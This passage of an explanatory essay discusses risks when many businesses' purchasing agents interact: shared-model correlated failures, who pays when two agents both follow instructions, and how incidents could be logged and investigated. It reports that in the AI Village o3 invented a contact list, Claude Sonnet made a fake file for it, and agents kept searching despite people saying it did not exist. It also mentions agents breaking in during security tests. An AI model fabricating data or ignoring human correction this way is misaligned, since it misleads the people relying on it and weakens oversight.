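When two suppliers' agents run on the same model, a second supplier gives less protection, even though the average number of failures may not change. Suppose a clinic uses two wholesalers, and each one's agent fails to process orders on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, both agents fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If a flaw in the shared model makes both fail together, the clinic cannot order from either wholesaler on three or four days a year.

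Critics of uniform standards can also cite financial markets, where many traders' programs may respond to the same signal at once. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which temporarily removed about $1 trillion from the value of US shares. Although those programs were not language models, purchasing agents could cause similar swings if they all switched to the cheapest supplier at the same moment.

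Supporters of common standards can reply that agents don't need to share a model to share definitions. TCAS units from competing manufacturers all follow the same rule for choosing directions, which would be useless if each manufacturer wrote its own. If a shared definition is wrong, everyone can see the mistake and correct it in one place, whereas 600 private definitions could hide many different mistakes.

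This reply is convincing for definitions and message formats, but it doesn't remove the risk from shared models. A marketplace could require companies to disclose which model they use, so that a clinic could choose a backup supplier with a different one. But using different models gives only partial protection. In the AI Village, which runs models from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

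### Who is responsible when both agents did their job?

Suppose the clinic and the seller ask an arbitrator who should pay for the €38,000 unit. The clinic can argue that only the seller knew the factory would start that night, and that one question from the seller would have prevented the loss. The seller can answer that the clinic chose the word, sent it from a verified account and never mentioned a review.

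Either company might also blame the marketplace, which accepted an undefined word in a field that triggered production. The marketplace could reply that it doesn't know every trade's customs, and that its members were free to propose a definition. The developer of the language model has the easiest defence, because its model followed both companies' instructions.

The seller controlled the last step before the loss became irreversible, which is a good reason for it to bear at least part of the cost. But if sellers always paid, buyers would have less reason to choose their words carefully. A fairer rule would make the seller pay if it starts production without stating its interpretation, and the buyer pay if it confirms a false interpretation. The confirmation would prevent mistakes and provide evidence of who made them.

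Companies can write such a rule into an agreement before they connect. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance to particular roles, such as the person who approves a system, because investigators may never find a single decisive error. People or organisations have to hold that responsibility, because the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter a program.

Responsibility for harm is harder to assign when many agents contribute to it. Imagine that 40 clinics' agents see a report of a possible shortage and each order an extra week of dialysis fluid. Every order follows its clinic's policy and none causes a shortage by itself, but together they empty the wholesalers' warehouses, and a clinic that ordered normally runs out. Reid and colleagues leave lawyers and regulators to decide whether existing law can deal with such cases. A marketplace might do more good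 by rationing orders during a shortage than by looking for someone to blame afterwards.

### Who would investigate?

The companies would normally investigate first, but each has only its own agent's records and has an interest in the result. In comments that Kotz summarises, two industry coalitions told NIST that organisations must be able to reconstruct failures and assign responsibility. They called for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did.

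Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the records of its own agent's actions and add them to a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. A common identity system would link every entry to a responsible organisation. The signature would stop a company from changing its account later, but it wouldn't prove that the record is true.

Even a complete log of messages could leave the cause unclear. In the clinic's case, the log would contain a valid order, an acceptance and a refused cancellation. The investigator would also need each company's definition of "authorised" and a record of how its agent interpreted the word. Agents would have to log that interpretation when they make the decision, because an explanation a model gives afterwards may not describe how it decided.

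US government agencies have begun to set out what companies should do after some AI incidents. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, list ten voluntary practices. The practices include preserving evidence, coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

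The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that use them. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's rules or controls. The break-ins during security tests seem to fit that description, but the clinic's order does not, because both agents followed their instructions. An interface failure could therefore fall outside the definition even if a patient died.

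A marketplace could fill part of this gap by requiring members to provide access to their logs and cooperate with an independent investigator. It would have to investigate its own role with particular care, since its schema might be part of the cause. On the open internet, nobody has a comparable right to both companies' records. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU could compare recordings from both aircraft with those of the controllers. Someone investigating the clinic's order would need both companies' consent, or a legal power to demand their records, to make a similar comparison.
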